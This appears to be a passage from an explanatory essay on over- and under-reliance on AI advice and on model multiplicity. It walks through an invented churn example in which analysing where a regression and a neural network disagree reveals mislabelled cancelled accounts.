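In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The model was right about 15 of the reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another worker's opinion of each review. This reduced over-reliance (following the model when it was wrong) but increased under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it was right). Accuracy did not change significantly.

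When the other workers usually agreed with the model, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. If the same shifts held for other models, second opinions would raise accuracy only for models that are right less than two thirds of the time. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

Participants whose second opinions often conflicted with the model also became more confident in their correct answers. Their confidence in their wrong answers did not change significantly.

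In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference, but accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four conditions than without second opinions. The opinions attributed to the other model came from the same crowd workers, so the experiment tested the effect of the label rather than advice from an actual second model.

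The most promising result came from letting people ask for a second opinion, though only about a third of those who could ask ever did. Among 31 people whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the model, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but the difference could be due to chance.

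Lu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who don't know how accurate a model is judge it partly by how often it agrees with them. This is risky if a manager and a churn model make the same mistakes. If the manager believes that long-standing customers never leave, and the model predicts that they will all stay, the manager will find the model most convincing about the customers it gets wrong.

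In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 American adults about situations such as tax audits, tumour detection and airline upgrades. Participants rated a model's fairness before and after learning that an equally good model would decide some cases differently. The average rating did not change significantly.

The participants did care how disputed cases were settled. They most preferred a human expert and least liked a random choice, although some philosophers consider random choice the fairest. They also disliked using one model and ignoring the other. Meyer and colleagues asked about hypothetical decisions, and an expert is more useful in some than in others. A doctor can examine a patient again, but staff at a telephone company may be no better than the models at predicting which customers will leave.

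The evidence about data scientists comes from interviews and comments on new tools. None of these studies measured whether seeing where models disagree helps data scientists choose better models.

### Choosing between a regression and a network

In the ALICE experiments, the logistic regression scored slightly higher than the network with all the features, so the choice between them was easy. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the network is slightly more accurate instead.

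To compare the models on equal terms, the company trains both on the same records with all 22 features and sets the thresholds so that each flags 380 of 1,400 test customers. The network classifies 1,120 customers correctly (80%) and the regression 1,106 (79%). They disagree on 98 customers, which gives a kappa of 0.82. The network is right about 56 of these and the regression about 42. Since both flag the same number of customers, the network's lead of 14 correct labels means that it flags seven more customers who actually leave. McNemar's statistic is 14²/98 = 2.0, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

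The company trains ten copies of the network from different random starts. On average, a copy and the regression label 98 customers differently, and two copies label 75 differently. Changing the random start therefore produces about three-quarters as much disagreement as there is between the network and the regression. But all ten copies give 42 customers the opposite label from the regression's, so random starts do not explain those disagreements.

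**A small decision tree can describe the disputed customers.** It shows that 30 of these 42 customers have monthly contracts and have been with the company for more than three years. The regression predicts that they will leave, and the networks predict that they will stay. The regression adds the effects of contract type and months with the company, whereas a network can learn that a monthly contract matters less for long-standing customers. The company can check this pattern by running the models on all its current customers, because finding it doesn't require true outcomes.

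Staff check the labels of all 98 disputed customers against their account histories, without seeing the models' predictions. They can skip the other 1,302 customers, on whom the models agree, because a wrong label there changes both models' scores equally. They find 12 errors. Ten involve long-standing customers with monthly contracts who cancelled during the quarter but whose accounts closed later, so the company recorded them as staying. These ten errors had favoured the network, and the other two had favoured the regression. After the corrections, the network correctly predicts 56 − 10 + 2 = 48 of the disputed customers, and the regression correctly predicts the other 50.

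The network no longer predicts better than the regression. The training records probably contain the same error, and the networks may have learned from it. The company should correct those records where it can, retrain both models and compare them on customers whose data it has not yet used. If the network still doesn't predict clearly better, the company should choose the regression, because people can read it.

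Some findings would change this choice, while others would not:

| Finding | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| After the corrections, most copies of the network beat the regression on new customers by more than a margin set in advance | Favours the network |
| The network is clearly better at finding leavers among the customers who bring in the most money | Favours the network, even if its overall lead is small |
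| The regression catches up after the analyst adds a term for long-standing customers with monthly contracts | Favours the regression |
| Kappa is 0.90 instead of 0.82 | None: fewer customers are affected, but kappa does not show which model is right about them |
| One of the ten networks has an unusually high test score | None, unless it also leads on new customers |
| SHAP ranks the features differently for the two models | None by itself |

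SHAP rankings normally differ between models of different types. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.68 between the attributions of two tree-based models, but 0.42 between those of a tree-based model and a logistic regression.

Similar rankings would not be a reason to choose the network either. Harris and Grzes suggest in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks* that if a forest and a network have equivalent explanations, accuracy could count for more in choosing between them. That makes sense when both models are hard to read. But the regression is already readable, so an explanation of the network that resembled the regression's coefficients would give the company little reason to switch.

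### Is the effort worthwhile?

A critic could object that the company should have chosen the regression at the start. He and Shaposhnik compared 15 models, including five modern interpretable ones, on four datasets and found that the best models often had similar accuracy. On loan data from FICO, a logistic regression and a neural network were both 74% accurate and agreed on 98% of cases. Lin likewise found that small decision trees could perform as well as larger ones on test data from FICO and COMPAS. When models agree on nearly all cases, a long investigation of their disagreements concerns only a few people.

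More data might also settle the question more directly. If the network's real advantage is one percentage point and the models disagree about 7% of customers, the company would need about 2,700 test customers for a lead of that size to be statistically significant. More training records could also improve both models.

The critic is right that the company can stop after the first comparison and use the regression unless the network clearly performs better. But more records from the same system would have repeated the error about cancelled accounts, and an interpretable model trained on them could have learned it too. The models' disagreements led staff to check 98 accounts and find that error. Disagreements can also show where new data would be most useful, as in the Boston areas with high crime rates.

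However, by the original labels, both models are wrong about another 238 customers, far more than the 98 they disagree about. Comparing the models further will not help with those 238. The company might do better to collect a new feature, such as whether a customer is about to move house.
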